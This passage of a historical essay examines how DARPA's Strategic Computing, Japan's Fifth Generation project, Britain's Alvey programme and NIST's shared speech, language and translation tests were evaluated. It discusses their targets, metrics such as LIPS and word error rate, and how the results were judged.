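Roland and Shiman credit the Navy for the success of the Pearl Harbor project, which they call a model for handing technology over to the armed services. The Navy knew what it needed, provided live data and tried out each version on site, whereas the Army had no use for a robot vehicle and left the work to DARPA. A later application supports their view. When DARPA proposed software to cut the time an Army corps needed to prepare a battle plan from three days to two hours, the Army saw a use for it, agreed to share the cost and worked closely with the contractors.

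But the Air Force was a committed user too. It planned much of the Pilot's Associate at its own laboratory and had flight crews advise on the design, and the project still failed to produce a working system. The project lacked live data and flight trials, which would have been hard to arrange for an unfinished system that was six times too slow.

The tasks also differed in difficulty. FRESH worked with reports about ships, which arrive in words and numbers, and a headquarters can wait 90 minutes for an answer, but a pilot in combat can't. A vehicle has to work out what it is looking at before it can apply any rules. Roland and Shiman note that expert systems did well at planning throughout the programme while computer vision lagged behind. Installing the land vehicle at an Army base with an enthusiastic colonel would not have removed the glare from pebbles that its vision system had to deal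 with. The Navy's methods probably explain why its software was useful so soon, but three applications are too few to separate the effect of the methods from that of an easier problem.

### Success or failure?

Salisbury concludes that the programme over-promised and under-delivered. DARPA had hoped for general-purpose tools, such as an expert system or a vision program that would serve many applications, and got neither. She credits it for speech recognition and language understanding, but argues that salvaging some treasures from a wreck "does not mean the ship has not sunk". She also points out that the detailed timetable relied on scheduled breakthroughs, so one delay could hold up everything that depended on it.

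Roland and Shiman put more of the blame on management. They count at least eight attempts to impose a management scheme on the programme, none of which lasted. Kahn kept his plans largely in his head, while Cooper wanted time lines. Ohlander proposed that one contractor in each area of AI should combine everyone's results into a working system, but he left before DARPA had properly tried it. Kahn, Cooper and Conway all left within a few months in 1985, before the Pilot's Associate contracts had begun. Jack Schwartz, who took over the computing office in 1987, compared the usual approach to swimming against a current and preferred to wait for a promising wave and ride it. Dated targets are not much use for measuring progress when the people who set them have left and their successors believe in a different approach.

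In *Computer technology*, a 2003 review of Roland and Shiman's book for *Issues in Science and Technology*, John Alic doubted that there was any simple way to judge Strategic Computing's results. Scientists judge research by citing it and building on it, customers judge products by buying them, and armed forces judge equipment by using it in the field. The programme was partly research and partly product development, so none of these tests quite fitted. Alic thought it would be misleading to call the whole programme a failure, especially as new military systems can take 15 or 20 years to reach the field.

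Alic is right about the programme as a whole, but the individual applications were easier to judge. DARPA had asked for a vehicle that could travel cross-country at up to 60 km/h, and the best official result was 20 km/h on a road. It wanted a pilot's assistant that worked in flight and did not get one. It wanted useful planning software for the Navy and got some. Each result is clear, but Alic's argument is a good reason not to combine them into a single verdict.

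The Good Science Project makes the strongest case for the vehicle, arguing that it may have done more for the underlying research than the other two applications combined, because it gave vision researchers a common problem and exposed the weaknesses of their methods. Funding for DARPA's vision research rose from $2–3 million a year to $8–9 million. Part of the new money went to Carnegie Mellon for Navlab, a van that carried computers and graduate students. Ohlander had backed Navlab because he doubted that Martin Marietta would have time for experiments. In 1995 a later Navlab drove itself for 98 per cent of a trip from Washington to San Diego, ten years before any vehicle finished DARPA's desert race.

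Navlab was a real achievement, and the programme deserves some credit for it, but it is weak support for milestones. It had no yearly speed targets or public demonstrations, so the researchers could work on accuracy first and rely on faster computers to increase its speed later. In early tests it moved at ten centimetres a second. It also owed much of its later success to neural networks, which learn from examples instead of following hand-written rules, and which Strategic Computing had largely discounted. The ambition to build a driverless vehicle did advance useful research, as the defenders say, but the scheduled demonstrations mostly hindered it.

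DART, a program that DARPA added later to plan the loading of military transport, reportedly helped American forces enough in the 1991 Gulf War to justify everything Strategic Computing had spent on AI. Roland and Shiman repeat this only as something people say. Even if it's true, it doesn't show whether the original milestones were met, since DART was not among the three applications of 1983.

Congress had insisted on those milestones but apparently never received a final account of them. DARPA's managers wrote but never released a plan for a second phase, which moved "machine intelligence" under the heading of software. According to Salisbury, no annual report or congressional testimony mentioned Strategic Computing after 1988.

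## How were Japan's Fifth Generation project and Britain's Alvey programme judged?

Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) spent about ¥54 billion over 11 years on the Fifth Generation Computer Systems project, which built computers for reasoning with stored knowledge. The project, which had helped DARPA win support for Strategic Computing, had a hard technical target of its own. Its engineers reached the lower end of that target by 1992, but hardly anyone outside the project used the computers. Britain's Alvey programme, partly a response to the Japanese project, had a budget of £350 million and an openly commercial purpose. Its director later conceded that its impact had been disappointing.

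### What MITI wanted

MITI's planners held well over a hundred meetings between 1979 and 1981. *Fifth Generation Computer System (FGCS) summary* (Kahaner, 1993) reproduces an account of the resulting plan by Koichi Furukawa, a deputy director of the project's research centre. The planners wanted a prototype with a thousand parallel processors that could perform between 100 million and 1 billion logical inferences per second. They allowed ten years for the work, divided into three stages.

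Furukawa also reports that the purpose of MITI's computer projects had changed. Earlier projects had helped Japanese companies catch up with foreign competitors. The Fifth Generation project was supposed to take risks and contribute to science worldwide, so sales may not be the right test of it.

The original plan also included a separate machine for storing and searching knowledge, and an "intelligent interface" that would let people use language, speech and pictures. David Warren, a British specialist in logic programming, called the plan "rather broad and fuzzy" in *Evaluation of the FGCS Project*. In *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project*, Bibel (1992) wrote that some of the later disappointment arose because the first report had included a grand vision of knowledge engineering for political reasons, and the public took it for a list of targets. If so, MITI was partly to blame for the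 misunderstanding.

The Fifth Generation project's aims narrowed over time. In the first stage (1982–84, about ¥8 billion), the researchers used Prolog, a programming language based on logic, but found it poorly suited to running many processes at once. One of them, Kazunori Ueda, designed a replacement that became the core of a new language, KL1. From then on, the researchers mainly built parallel computers for KL1 and wrote software in it. During the second stage (1985–88, ¥22 billion), they stopped working on speech and images. They spent the third stage (1989–92, about ¥25 billion) assembling the prototype, and MITI added a year for testing and improvements.

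The table compares the plan with the results in the official evaluation, the *Fifth Generation Computer Project Final Evaluation Report* (MITI Committee for Development of Basic Computer Technology, 1993).

| Original aim | Result by March 1993 |
|---|---|
| 100 million to 1 billion inferences per second | Peaks of 156 million and 153 million on two machines |
| A prototype with a thousand processors | 512 in the largest machine; over 1,000 in five models added together |
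| A machine for knowledge bases | No separate machine; the parallel computers had a file system |
| An interface for language, speech and images | Tools for processing Japanese; no complete interface |
| Ten years | Eleven years |

### Counting inferences

In logic programming, the programmer writes facts and rules, and the computer applies them to answer questions. Suppose one rule is that parents are older than their children. If the question is whether Ann is older than Bob, the computer uses the rule to replace it with the question of whether Ann is Bob's parent. That step is one logical inference. *Logical inferences per second*, or LIPS, is the number of such steps a computer can do in a second.

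Warren thought the achievement was remarkable. When MITI announced the project, Prolog ran at 40,000 logical inferences per second at best, and large parallel computers hardly existed. The project's fastest machine was about 3,900 times faster. Warren added that an inference in KL1 was not quite as powerful as one in Prolog, so the real gain was somewhat smaller. KL1 also lacked Prolog's built-in ability to search for a solution by trying alternatives.

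Whether the machines beat the target depends on which version of it one uses. The MITI committee put the target at 100 million LIPS and reported that the machines had far exceeded it. Furukawa gave a range of up to 1 billion LIPS, which the machines had just entered. He projected that a large cabinet of processors might reach 1 billion LIPS in about 2000.

A bigger problem is that LIPS counts steps without regard to whether they are useful. Consider a program that reverses a list of 30 names. One simple method is to reverse everything after the first name and then walk to the end of the result to add the first name there. It repeats this for every shorter list, which takes 496 inferences. A better method moves the names one at a time onto the front of a new list, and needs only 32. A computer running at 100 million LIPS takes 5.0 millionths of a second with the first method. A computer with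 a tenth of that speed takes 3.2 millionths with the second, so it finishes first. (The slow method was in fact a standard way of measuring the speed of Prolog systems.)

A program written without logic programming might do the same job with no logical inferences at all. LIPS is therefore a sensible way to compare two machines that run the same logic program, but funders can't use it to judge whether logic programming was the right choice. MITI had made that choice at the start, and measuring the project's progress in LIPS was unlikely to show that the choice was wrong.

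### Ordinary computers catch up

The official figures give some evidence of how fast conventional computers were improving. The committee reported that the project's fastest machines were about 100 times as fast as a general-purpose mainframe, which puts the mainframe at roughly 1.5 million LIPS, nearly 40 times the best speed available when the project began. Very roughly, a funder who had waited would have gained a 40-fold speedup without funding the project, and the project's machines added another factor of 100 by using hundreds of processors. Each processor peaked at only 0.3 to 0.6 million LIPS, less than the mainframe.

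By 1992, the project's smaller machines, the PSI workstations, had lost their advantage. Warren reported that advanced commercial processors ran Prolog and similar languages at least as fast as the PSI. He thought commercial parallel computers might also come close to the project's big machines if someone moved the software onto them. This kind of lead is hard to keep because processors improve so quickly. By Furukawa's figures, the speed of a single processor in the project's own workstations had quadrupled every three years. If ordinary processors improve at that rate, a special design that starts out ten times as fast loses its lead in five years.

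Bibel disagreed about the long run, when he expected specialised machines to become crucial for logic programming. They haven't, but nobody could have settled the question in 1992 because the project had not yet run its software on good commercial hardware.

### Applications

Faster processing also did little for the parts of the plan that had most excited the public. The MITI committee explained that treating speech and pictures as knowledge, rather than as numerical data, required an enormous amount of organised background knowledge. A thousand processors could search this knowledge quickly, but people had to compile it first. Faster processing alone would not have fixed the Pilot's Associate either.

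Fifth Generation researchers built about 20 experimental applications, some in areas the original plan had not mentioned. A legal program called HELIC-II used statutes and past cases to suggest how the law might apply to a new case. Its first reasoning module took about nine person-months to write. A theorem prover, MGTP, solved part of an open problem in group theory, a branch of algebra.

These programs were good evidence that the machines worked. MGTP ran more than 200 times faster on 256 processors than on one, which is unusually close to the ideal 256-fold speedup. The committee also reported that MGTP was 400 to 1,000 times faster than established provers on workstations. But if parallel processing accounts for a factor of 200, only a factor of two to five is left for better algorithms and everything else. Judging whether the special hardware was worth having would have required a comparison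 with a prover for 256 ordinary processors, developed with the same money and effort.

Warren wrote that the project had to show its applications performed better than they would have under other approaches "with comparable implementation effort", and that good speedups alone were not enough.

### The visitors' verdict

Most of the foreign assessments of the Fifth Generation project come from a closed workshop in Tokyo on 3 June 1992. ICOT, the institute that MITI had created to run the project, described the arrangements in its *Guide to the FGCS Project Evaluation Workshop*. Kazuhiro Fuchi, who directed ICOT's research, chaired the meeting. The foreign guests were scientists who had "cooperated and encouraged" the project, and one stated aim was to thank them. Ten of them each had ten minutes to give an evaluation and five more for questions.

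The event was a poor way to get an independent opinion. Ehud Shapiro (1992), an Israeli computer scientist who had helped inspire the project's approach, compared it to "a well-orchestrated psychological warfare" against the two MITI officials present. One after another, members of what he called the "Logic Programming Mafia" praised the project and urged MITI to keep ICOT going. Shapiro did the same, and acknowledged that they might all have been right.

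The written reports are useful because even friendly reviewers agreed on several weaknesses. Shapiro wrote that ICOT had reached its technological goals, and that its applications showed the approach was practical but did not show it was better. He blamed this partly on a lack of time, but mainly on the artificial setting in which the applications were developed. He thought that people who need an application should develop it where they need it. The US Navy's planning software was developed in much that way.

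Hervé Gallaire, who had led a similar laboratory in Europe, did not dispute the project's scientific success in *Report on FGCS Project*, but he had hoped to see "actual use" of the technology by the end and found little. He was particularly disappointed that it did not seem to be affecting Japanese computer makers, since they had supplied staff and worked as subcontractors. Michard (1992), in *Report for the Evaluation of the FGCS Project*, was less impressed by the demonstrations and thought that other groups had done similar things on conventional computers. As an outsider to the field, Michard was a weaker judge of the science but had less at stake.

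Rick Stevens of Argonne National Laboratory in the United States gave the bluntest verdicts, in *Some Thoughts on the FGCS Project*. He concluded that a whole useful computing system could be built on logic programming, but that special hardware did not give such systems a performance advantage, and that they were not so much easier to use that people would immediately switch. He also thought that outsiders were mistaking basic research, in which a negative result is worth having, for product development, in which failing to reach a product counts as failure.

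Stevens is right that the standard matters, but outsiders were not the only ones confused about which standard applied. MITI called the project research but gave it fixed stages and required it to deliver hardware. Warren thought this framework was better suited to industrial development and had kept the researchers from changing direction. If basic research is allowed to produce negative results, its managers also need the freedom to change course in response.

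### The official verdict and the defence

MITI's committee had begun its own evaluation in November 1991, five months before the project was originally due to end. This evaluation was not entirely independent either. Six members of its working group are listed as participants in the Tokyo workshop, and three of the six came from the government's Electrotechnical Laboratory or the telephone company NTT, which had both taken part in the project.

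The committee's final report, of March 1993, was very favourable. The committee judged that the project had opened up a new generation of computers and met most of its original goals, though its criteria were sometimes generous. For example, it counted the goal of a knowledge-base machine as achieved because the parallel computers had a file system. It was more candid about applications, admitting that many problems remained before anyone could build full-scale practical systems. It also noted that private companies had worked hard on products such as machine translation because they expected practical knowledge processing soon, but had found that their systems worked only within narrow limits.

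Participants and their supporters mostly defended the project on other grounds. Fuchi had already told Creative Computing (1984) that a country does not need a national project for short-term benefits, because companies can manage those themselves. Bibel made the most careful version of this argument, describing four ways to judge such a project. An accountant would check the original targets, a journalist would compare the results with public expectations, and an economist would look for economic impact, which he put at "probably close to zero". Bibel preferred to ask, as a scientist, how the world differed from what it would have been without the project. By that standard he called it an outstanding success, though he acknowledged that his long involvement might have biased him.

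His question is the right one but very hard to answer. Bibel counted foreign programmes such as Alvey among the effects of the Fifth Generation project. But governments set those up soon after Japan announced the project in 1981, so they show how much the plan alarmed those governments and can't be used to judge the research that followed.

The training of researchers is a stronger point. ICOT borrowed most of its staff from companies for three years at a time, and they returned with contacts abroad and experience of parallel computing. Ishikawa (1993), in *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project*, counts around 100 young engineers, while Bibel speaks of hundreds of researchers. Gallaire expected Japanese companies to rely heavily on these people when they started building parallel systems. To find out how useful the training was, MITI would have had to track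 the researchers after they returned to their companies.

The project's lasting technical contribution was probably its software. KL1 and its operating system, PIMOS, showed that programmers could write large parallel programs in a logic language. The first version of PIMOS had about 44,000 lines, and ICOT finished it roughly half a year after the experimental machine it ran on was ready. Keith Clark of Imperial College expected this software to outlast the hardware, and in *FGCS Project Evaluation Report* (1992) he asked whether ICOT had really needed to build five machines.

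MITI agreed to give the software away, which almost every visitor praised, but most of it ran only on ICOT's own computers. A version for ordinary Unix machines was good enough for learning KL1 but could not run the large programs. MITI therefore paid for a two-year follow-on project, starting in April 1993, to move the software to standard hardware. This was sensible, but outside researchers could not properly test the project's main claims until after the official verdict on them.

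### Alvey and competitiveness

Alvey's purpose was much clearer. The British government had set up a committee in 1982 at the request of the information technology industry, which was worried about foreign competition. When ministers announced their response in Parliament in April 1983, they began with the "future competitiveness of our IT industry" (Hansard, 1983). *Policy-making in information technology* (Keliher, 1987) examined why a government that wanted to withdraw from the market was putting money into one of its fastest-growing sectors.

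The Alvey programme was to last five years. Two ministries and the research council for science and engineering ran it together, and it covered knowledge-based systems, software engineering, advanced chips and the ways people interact with computers. In an answer recorded in Hansard (1988), a minister described the work as "pre-competitive", meaning that rival companies can share the research because it stops short of the products they will sell against each other. Each company then has to turn the research into products by itself, after its part in the programme has ended.

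Alvey had no single headline number like LIPS. Unusually, outside teams from the universities of Sussex and Manchester studied it while it was still running. Guy and Georghiou (1989) called this "real-time evaluation" in *Real-time evaluation and the management of mission-oriented research*. The method has a clear advantage over evaluating a project when it is almost over, as MITI did. Evaluators who start early can ask companies what they expect before anyone knows how the project turned out, and can tell managers about problems in time to fix them.

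Although Alvey was closely monitored, its economic effects could not be judged quickly. The NAO's value-for-money report, *The Alvey Programme for Advanced Information Technology* (1988), came out three months before the five-year programme was due to end. The university teams' full report, Guy's *Evaluation of the Alvey programme for advanced information technology* (1991), followed three years later. Even then it was early to judge whether the research had changed an industry's position in the world market, and other factors, such as exchange rates and American competition, would also have affected sales.

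Brian Oakley, who directed Alvey from 1983 to 1987, gives a mixed verdict in *Look Back in Alvey*. He credits the programme with better collaboration between companies and universities and with a pool of highly skilled technologists. He also describes its overall impact as "apparently less than optimal", and argues that paying for research and development is not enough by itself to build a high-technology industry. His criticism is more credible than his praise, since he had every reason to defend the programme. But his explanation is also convenient for him, because it attributes the failure to things outside his responsibility as a research director.

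Neither programme is a perfect example of technical success without economic success. Japan's programme had a technical target that anyone could check, but MITI had said from the start that it wanted more than to help its industry. Alvey was plainly meant to help industry, but it had no comparable technical target. In both cases, officials could count what the researchers produced, such as inferences or joint projects, years before they could tell whether anyone would buy the results. In Japan, ICOT could have checked demand early and at little cost by giving a few companies the same problem to solve on its machines and on commercial ones, and seeing which they chose to keep using.

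## Did shared tests run by an outside body measure progress better?

When DARPA resumed large-scale speech research in 1984, it first agreed on scoring rules with the researchers, to avoid another dispute like the one over the 1976 tests. The National Bureau of Standards, a government measurement laboratory that later became the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), then ran tests every year. This worked well for speech recognition, giving DARPA error rates that it could compare between laboratories and, with some care, between years. It worked less well for translation and for extracting facts from text, because people often disagree about the right answer.

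### The same test for everyone

Laboratories trained their systems on shared recordings and transcripts. NIST then sent out new recordings, the laboratories returned their systems' output, and NIST scored it against careful human transcripts.

The usual score was the *word error rate*. It is the number of substituted, deleted and inserted words ($S$, $D$ and $I$) divided by the number of words the person actually said ($N$):

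$$\text{WER}=\frac{S+D+I}{N}$$

Suppose someone says "show me the late flights to Boston" and the computer prints "show me late flights up to Austin". It has deleted "the", inserted "up" and substituted "Austin" for "Boston". That is three errors in seven spoken words, an error rate of 43 per cent. The three errors count equally, although a traveller would care only about the wrong city.

By 1993 the rules also controlled how hard the task was. *1993 Benchmark Tests for the ARPA Spoken Language Program* (Pallett, Fiscus and colleagues, 1994) describes a main test of speech read aloud from the *Wall Street Journal*. Every laboratory had to submit at least one result using the same training data and the same statistical model of which words tend to follow which. This dealt with the biggest weakness of the 1976 comparison, which was that each team had chosen its own grammar. Optional extra tests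 covered problems such as unfamiliar microphones and background music.

Laboratories without DARPA money could enter too. LIMSI, a French laboratory, had the lowest error rate on the main 1993 test, although its lead over Cambridge University was not statistically significant. Carnegie Mellon had the best result of any DARPA contractor, and that result did not differ significantly from Cambridge's either. DARPA therefore learned that some laboratories it did not fund were about as good as the best one it did, which it could not have learned from its contractors' demonstrations.

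The tests were less precise than the decimal places in their scores suggest. Ten people read the sentences for the main test in 1993, and three caused far more errors than the rest. Those three spoke at 165 to 175 words a minute, and the others at about 115 to 145. Choosing a different ten speakers could have noticeably changed all the scores, and NIST concluded that larger test sets would have been more informative.

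### From newspapers to broadcasts

NIST's own account of the tests, *Measurements in Support of Research Accomplishments*, explains that programme managers generally moved researchers to harder material once they had made substantial progress. Early tests used Resource Management, a collection of commands and queries read aloud, with a vocabulary of about 1,000 words. *DARPA February 1992 Pilot Corpus CSR "Dry Run" Benchmark Test Results* (Pallett, 1992) reports plans for its successor, the *Wall Street Journal* collection, which had a much larger vocabulary and less predictable sentences. But people reading a newspaper aloud into a good microphone rarely hesitate and don't talk over music, so in 1995 NIST tried recordings of a radio business programme.

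The lowest error rate on the radio programme was 27 per cent, which NIST found encouraging enough to justify building a large collection of radio and television news. *1998 Broadcast News Benchmark Test Results* (Pallett, Fiscus and colleagues, 1998) gives the lowest rate on that collection as 16.2 per cent in 1997 and 13.5 per cent in 1998. The recordings changed from year to year, so these figures are only roughly comparable, but the error rate halved in three years, and easier recordings alone can't explain so large a drop.

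However, the most accurate system of 1998 took about 83 days to transcribe an hour of news, roughly 2,000 times the length of the recording. NIST also ran a contest for systems that took less than ten times the recording's length, and the best of these got 16.1 per cent of words wrong. This faster system was far better for almost any practical purpose, but it would have ranked lower on error rate alone. Huang and colleagues write that Dragon's commercial dictation program of 1997 succeeded because its simpler algorithms gave a better trade-off between cost and performance, not because it had a lower error rate.

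The word error rate could also make a system look less useful than it was. In another 1998 test, researchers searched about 100 hours of broadcasts for stories on 23 subjects, such as fatal air crashes. NIST scored the searches from 0 to 1 according to how high they ranked the relevant stories. A group at the University of Massachusetts scored 0.567 with perfect transcripts and 0.508 with transcripts from a speech recogniser. The recogniser's errors lowered the group's score by only about a tenth, and NIST was surprised at how slowly search results got worse as word errors increased. Officials could have used the technology to search old news broadcasts well before it was good enough to produce subtitles.

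### Questions about flights

DARPA also wanted computers to answer spoken questions, and tested this with the Air Travel Information System (ATIS). Wayne explains in *A Snapshot of Two DARPA Speech and Natural Language Programs* that researchers collected the questions by having people talk to a simulated system containing airline timetable data, while a person out of sight did the computer's work. The questions were spontaneous, so some were vague or depended on the speaker's earlier questions.

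NIST therefore needed rules for what a question meant and whether it had an answer. As the rulebook grew each year, NIST began to count questions it would once have thrown out as unanswerable. Pallett and colleagues report that NIST counted 67 per cent of questions in 1992 and 80 per cent in 1993. The table shows the lowest error rates for spoken questions.

| Type of question | 1992 | 1993 |
|---|---|---|
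| Self-contained | 10.2% | 8.9% |
| Dependent on earlier questions | 12.5% | 17.5% |
| All answerable questions | 11.0% | 13.2% |

Systems did better on self-contained questions, even though the results in the bottom row got worse. NIST suspected that the expanded rulebook had let in harder questions of the other type.

The scoring changed in 1993 too. NIST had previously given two penalty points for a wrong answer and one for "no answer". If a system's best guess has a probability $p$ of being right, guessing adds $2(1-p)$ points on average, so the system should guess only when $p$ is above one half. DARPA's programme manager decided that a wrong answer and "no answer" should each receive one point. Under that rule guessing adds $1-p$ points on average, which is less than 1 whenever $p$ is above zero, so a system should never decline to answer. Most developers changed their systems to suit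 the new rule, and "no answer" almost disappeared from the results.

This probably made the systems worse for travellers, who would rather hear "I don't know" than get the wrong departure time. It also makes the improvement on self-contained questions harder to interpret. The 1992 figures in the table already count both kinds of failure equally, but developers had built the 1992 systems for the old rule, so some of the fall from 10.2 to 8.9 per cent may have come from lucky guesses.

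### Filling in forms

The Message Understanding Conferences tested programs that extract facts from text. The Navy began them in 1987 with DARPA's support, and only researchers who submitted a system for testing could attend. Each program read messages or news articles and filled in a form about events of a certain kind. For a terrorist attack, it might have to enter the type of attack, the place and the victims. *Message Understanding Conference* (Grishman and Sundheim, 1996) reports that the form had 10 slots in 1989, 18 in 1991, 24 in 1992 and 47 for one of the tasks in 1993.

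The organisers used two scores. *Recall* is the share of the slots in the answer key that the program filled correctly, and *precision* is the share of the program's filled slots that were correct. If the key has 20 filled slots and a program fills 15, of which 12 are right, its recall is 12/20, or 60 per cent, and its precision is 12/15, or 80 per cent. A program can raise its precision by filling only the slots it is most likely to get right, but this will lower its recall.

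In 1993 the best system had 57 per cent recall and 64 per cent precision. Most teams had worked on that year's tasks for six months, and much of what they built was useful only for those tasks. Grishman and Sundheim write that it was unclear how much progress anyone was making on the underlying technology. So for the 1995 conference the organisers simplified the form, chose a new subject (changes of company executives) and gave the teams about four weeks. The best system that year had 47 per cent recall and 70 per cent precision.

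Those scores are not obviously better than the 1993 ones, but the teams got them in a fraction of the time. Any progress was mostly in how quickly researchers could adapt a system to a new subject, which neither recall nor precision measures. Even this comparison is rough, because the simpler form must also have helped. Chinchor, Lewis and Hirschman (1993), analyzing the 1991 conference in *Evaluating Message Understanding Systems*, add that evaluations often don't establish whether differences in scores are statistically significant.

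The clearest success came on a narrower task in 1995, when programs also had to mark all the names of people, organisations and places in *Wall Street Journal* articles. The best program had 96 per cent recall and 97 per cent precision, and companies soon sold a couple of these systems. Grishman and Sundheim saw little point in running the same test again.

The organisers were worried that programs were relying on shallow pattern matching, so they also tried to test deeper understanding. They proposed three tasks:

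- deciding which sense of a word the writer meant
- working out the grammatical relations within each sentence
- finding all the phrases that refer to the same thing, such as "Mr. James" and "he"

Volunteers struggled to write answer keys for all three tasks. The dictionary's distinctions between senses were too fine to apply consistently, and almost every new grammatical construction raised questions that the volunteers had to settle as a group. The organisers dropped the first two tasks and kept the third, although its rules were also remarkably hard to write. Because a shared test needs an answer key that people can agree on, the abilities that most needed measuring were often the hardest to include.

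### Translation without an answer key

Translation has no single correct output, and the three systems DARPA funded were harder still to compare because each translated from a different language and they relied on human help to different degrees. *Evaluation of Machine Translation*, by White, O'Connell and Carlson, explains how DARPA tried to compare them in 1992.

One method was a comprehension test. Professional translators put English business articles into French, Spanish and Japanese, and the systems translated them back. Twelve readers then answered multiple-choice questions about the results. Because all the systems worked from translations of the same articles, DARPA could compare a French system with a Japanese one. But any mistake by the professional translator would have counted against the system.

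In the other method, a quality panel of three professional translators for each language scored each translation for errors. Both methods gave meaningful results but took a lot of work and needed specialists.

For 1993 DARPA tried a faster method on the same translations. Nine people who spoke only English used a five-point scale to judge *adequacy*, or how much of the meaning of a human translation also appeared in the machine's version. They separately judged *fluency*, or how well formed each sentence was. John Carroll had used a similar pair of scales for ALPAC. The panel had needed 26 minutes for each passage, while the new judges needed 11 minutes for adequacy and 4 for fluency.

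The new scores also distinguished better between systems. White and colleagues measured this by dividing the variation between systems by the average variation within each system's scores, so a higher ratio is better.

| Method | Sensitivity |
|---|---|
| Quality panel | 2.2 |
| Adequacy, five-point scale | 4.1 |
| Adequacy, three-point scale | 1.3 |
| Fluency, five-point scale | 3.3 |
| Fluency, three-point scale | 3.6 |

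The number of points on the scale made a surprisingly large difference. With three points instead of five, the adequacy test was worse than the panel. Each system's scores also varied widely between passages, and the human translations used for comparison were not by professionals. But all three methods ranked the same system first (IBM's CANDIDE, with human help) and the same one last, which is some evidence that they were measuring something real.

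Quality scores alone would still have been a poor guide to how useful the systems were. People using CANDIDE took 69 per cent of the time they needed to translate on their own, while people using PANGLOSS, the Spanish system, took 150 per cent. DARPA's evaluators recorded these times alongside the scores and planned to bring back a comprehension test for the full 1993 evaluation because it measured something that adequacy and fluency did not.

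### A fivefold cut in errors

DARPA's spending on speech research declined in the late 1990s. Systems still got 25 to 30 per cent of words wrong in telephone conversations, where people interrupt themselves, mumble and start again. Nelson Morgan, who directed a research institute in Berkeley, recalled in Speech Technology's *What's New in Government-sponsored Speech Recognition Research* that people nonetheless commonly called speech recognition essentially solved.

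In 2002 DARPA started a programme called Effective, Affordable, Reusable Speech-to-Text (EARS), which was supposed to cut errors in conversational speech to a fifth within five years. If the error rate falls by the same proportion $r$ every year, then

$$(1-r)^5=\tfrac{1}{5},\qquad r=1-5^{-1/5}\approx 0.275$$

so researchers had to remove more than a quarter of the remaining errors each year. They also had to make the systems much faster.

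DARPA planned to make "go/no-go" decisions about the programme by checking results against yearly targets, so it needed a test that stayed equally hard. The old practice of using new recordings every year didn't provide one. The best system got 13.5 per cent of words wrong on the 1998 broadcasts. The starting error rate for EARS in 2002, on different broadcasts, was 18.0 per cent, although nobody thought the technology had got worse.

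EARS had a fixed test as well as the usual new one. *EARS STT Overview* (Woodland, 2004) explains that contractors ran their systems on the same recordings each year but never received the transcripts or detailed results, which made it hard to tune a system to the test. *The EARS Fall 2004 Rich Transcription Evaluation Plan* (2004) allowed only DARPA's contractors to run the fixed test.

The table gives the targets for telephone conversations. The time limit is a multiple of the recording's length.

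| Year | Target | Time limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | Starting point | None | 27.8% |
| 2003 | 22.2% | None | 17.4% |
| 2004 | 15.6% | 20 times | 13.5% |
| 2005 | 10.0% | 10 times | Programme had ended |
| 2007 | 5.6% | Same as recording | Programme had ended |

*The 2004 BBN/LIMSI 20xRT English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition System* (Prasad, Matsoukas and colleagues, 2005) describes the joint system that produced the 2004 result. It took 18.3 times the length of a recording to transcribe it, compared with 480 times for the two laboratories' system of the year before. So EARS halved the error rate in two years, ahead of schedule, and made the systems far faster.

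EARS ended before it could reach the fivefold goal. *Advances in Speech Transcription at IBM under the DARPA EARS Program* (Chen, Kingsbury and colleagues, 2006) dates the programme from 2002 to 2004. From 2005 the tests listed in NIST's *Rich Transcription Evaluation* concentrated on meetings, and NIST's *Benchmark Tests* lists translation tests from 2006 for GALE, the programme that succeeded EARS. A go/no-go rule gives a funder a clear reason to stop a programme that misses its targets, but the funder can still stop one that meets them.

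The last targets might have been out of reach anyway. Woodland warned that those after 2004 were extremely challenging, and that part of the measured error was not the computer's fault, since two careful people will transcribe some mumbled words differently. Suppose such disagreements add 2 percentage points to every score. Then going from 27.8 to 5.6 per cent means cutting the computer's real errors from 25.8 to 3.6, which is a sevenfold reduction and not a fivefold one. The EARS laboratories proposed scoring only the words on which two independent human transcripts agreed. (On another set of telephone conversations, researchers reported an error rate of 5.5 per cent in 2017, ten years after DARPA's deadline.)

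Much of the improvement in 2004 came from data. DARPA had paid for a new collection of telephone calls, which supplied 1,930 of the 2,300 hours of transcribed conversation that the laboratories could now train on. The main improvements BBN listed for its system add up to 5.1 percentage points, and the new data accounts for 3.5 of them. IBM also used about ten times as much data as before. This was real progress in transcribing calls, but a funder who used the falling error rate to measure new ideas would have overestimated how many there were.

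### Did the tests narrow research?

According to the National Research Council, shared tests let everyone see which techniques performed best, so every participant quickly adopted those techniques, which soon appeared in products. The council adds that the tests may have narrowed the range of approaches researchers tried, and that critics saw them as a sign that DARPA cared less about basic research.

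There is good evidence that systems became more alike. By 1995 most of the fact-extraction programs used the same technique, a series of simple pattern matchers, and their scores were close together. Ralph Grishman's group at New York University had believed in analysing the full grammar of every sentence first. His history of the field, *MUCking In, or Fifty Years in Information Extraction* (Grishman, 2025), notes that the group modified this approach for the 1995 test.

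Grishman nevertheless defends the tests. He writes that systems were compared so little before them that it was hard to tell whether the field was making progress, and that improvements on one task often helped with related ones. He took part in the conferences and helped to plan the 1995 one, so he is not neutral, but his first point is plainly right. Sparck Jones (2001) is more reserved in *Automatic language and information processing*. She reports the claim that DARPA's evaluations had substantially raised performance, but points out that these laboratory tests rested on very strong assumptions.

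Morgan reports that DARPA also set aside money in EARS for approaches radically different from existing systems, and intended to move any successes into the main programme later.

The history of neural networks is probably the best test of the narrowing argument. According to Huang and colleagues, the leading speech systems until about 2010 typically combined hidden Markov models with one particular way of modelling sounds. Deep neural networks then took over the modelling of sounds and cut errors significantly. The tests had not shut neural networks out, though a critic can say that yearly competitions had kept the field refining an inferior method. In 2004 LIMSI used a neural network to help predict the next word, which removed 0.3 to 0.5 percentage points of error. Researchers could also show that the new deep neural network systems were better by running them on Switchboard, a collection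 of telephone conversations that DARPA's tests had used for years.

The tests made it easy to show that a method was better once it worked, but they gave laboratories much less reason to spend years on one that was still losing. The criticism therefore has some merit, though nobody can say how much sooner neural networks would have succeeded without the competitions. It is equally hard to say how much the tests contributed to progress in speech recognition, because computers became much faster and training collections much larger over the same period, and DARPA ran no comparable programme without shared tests. Huang and colleagues do call the common collections of speech critical, and NIST and its partners distributed many of them.

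DARPA's later funding for speech research lasted into the late 1990s, far longer than its funding in the 1970s had. Comparable scores presumably helped managers defend it. But good scores on news broadcasts may also have encouraged the belief that speech recognition was solved, even though the same technology was doing badly on ordinary conversation.

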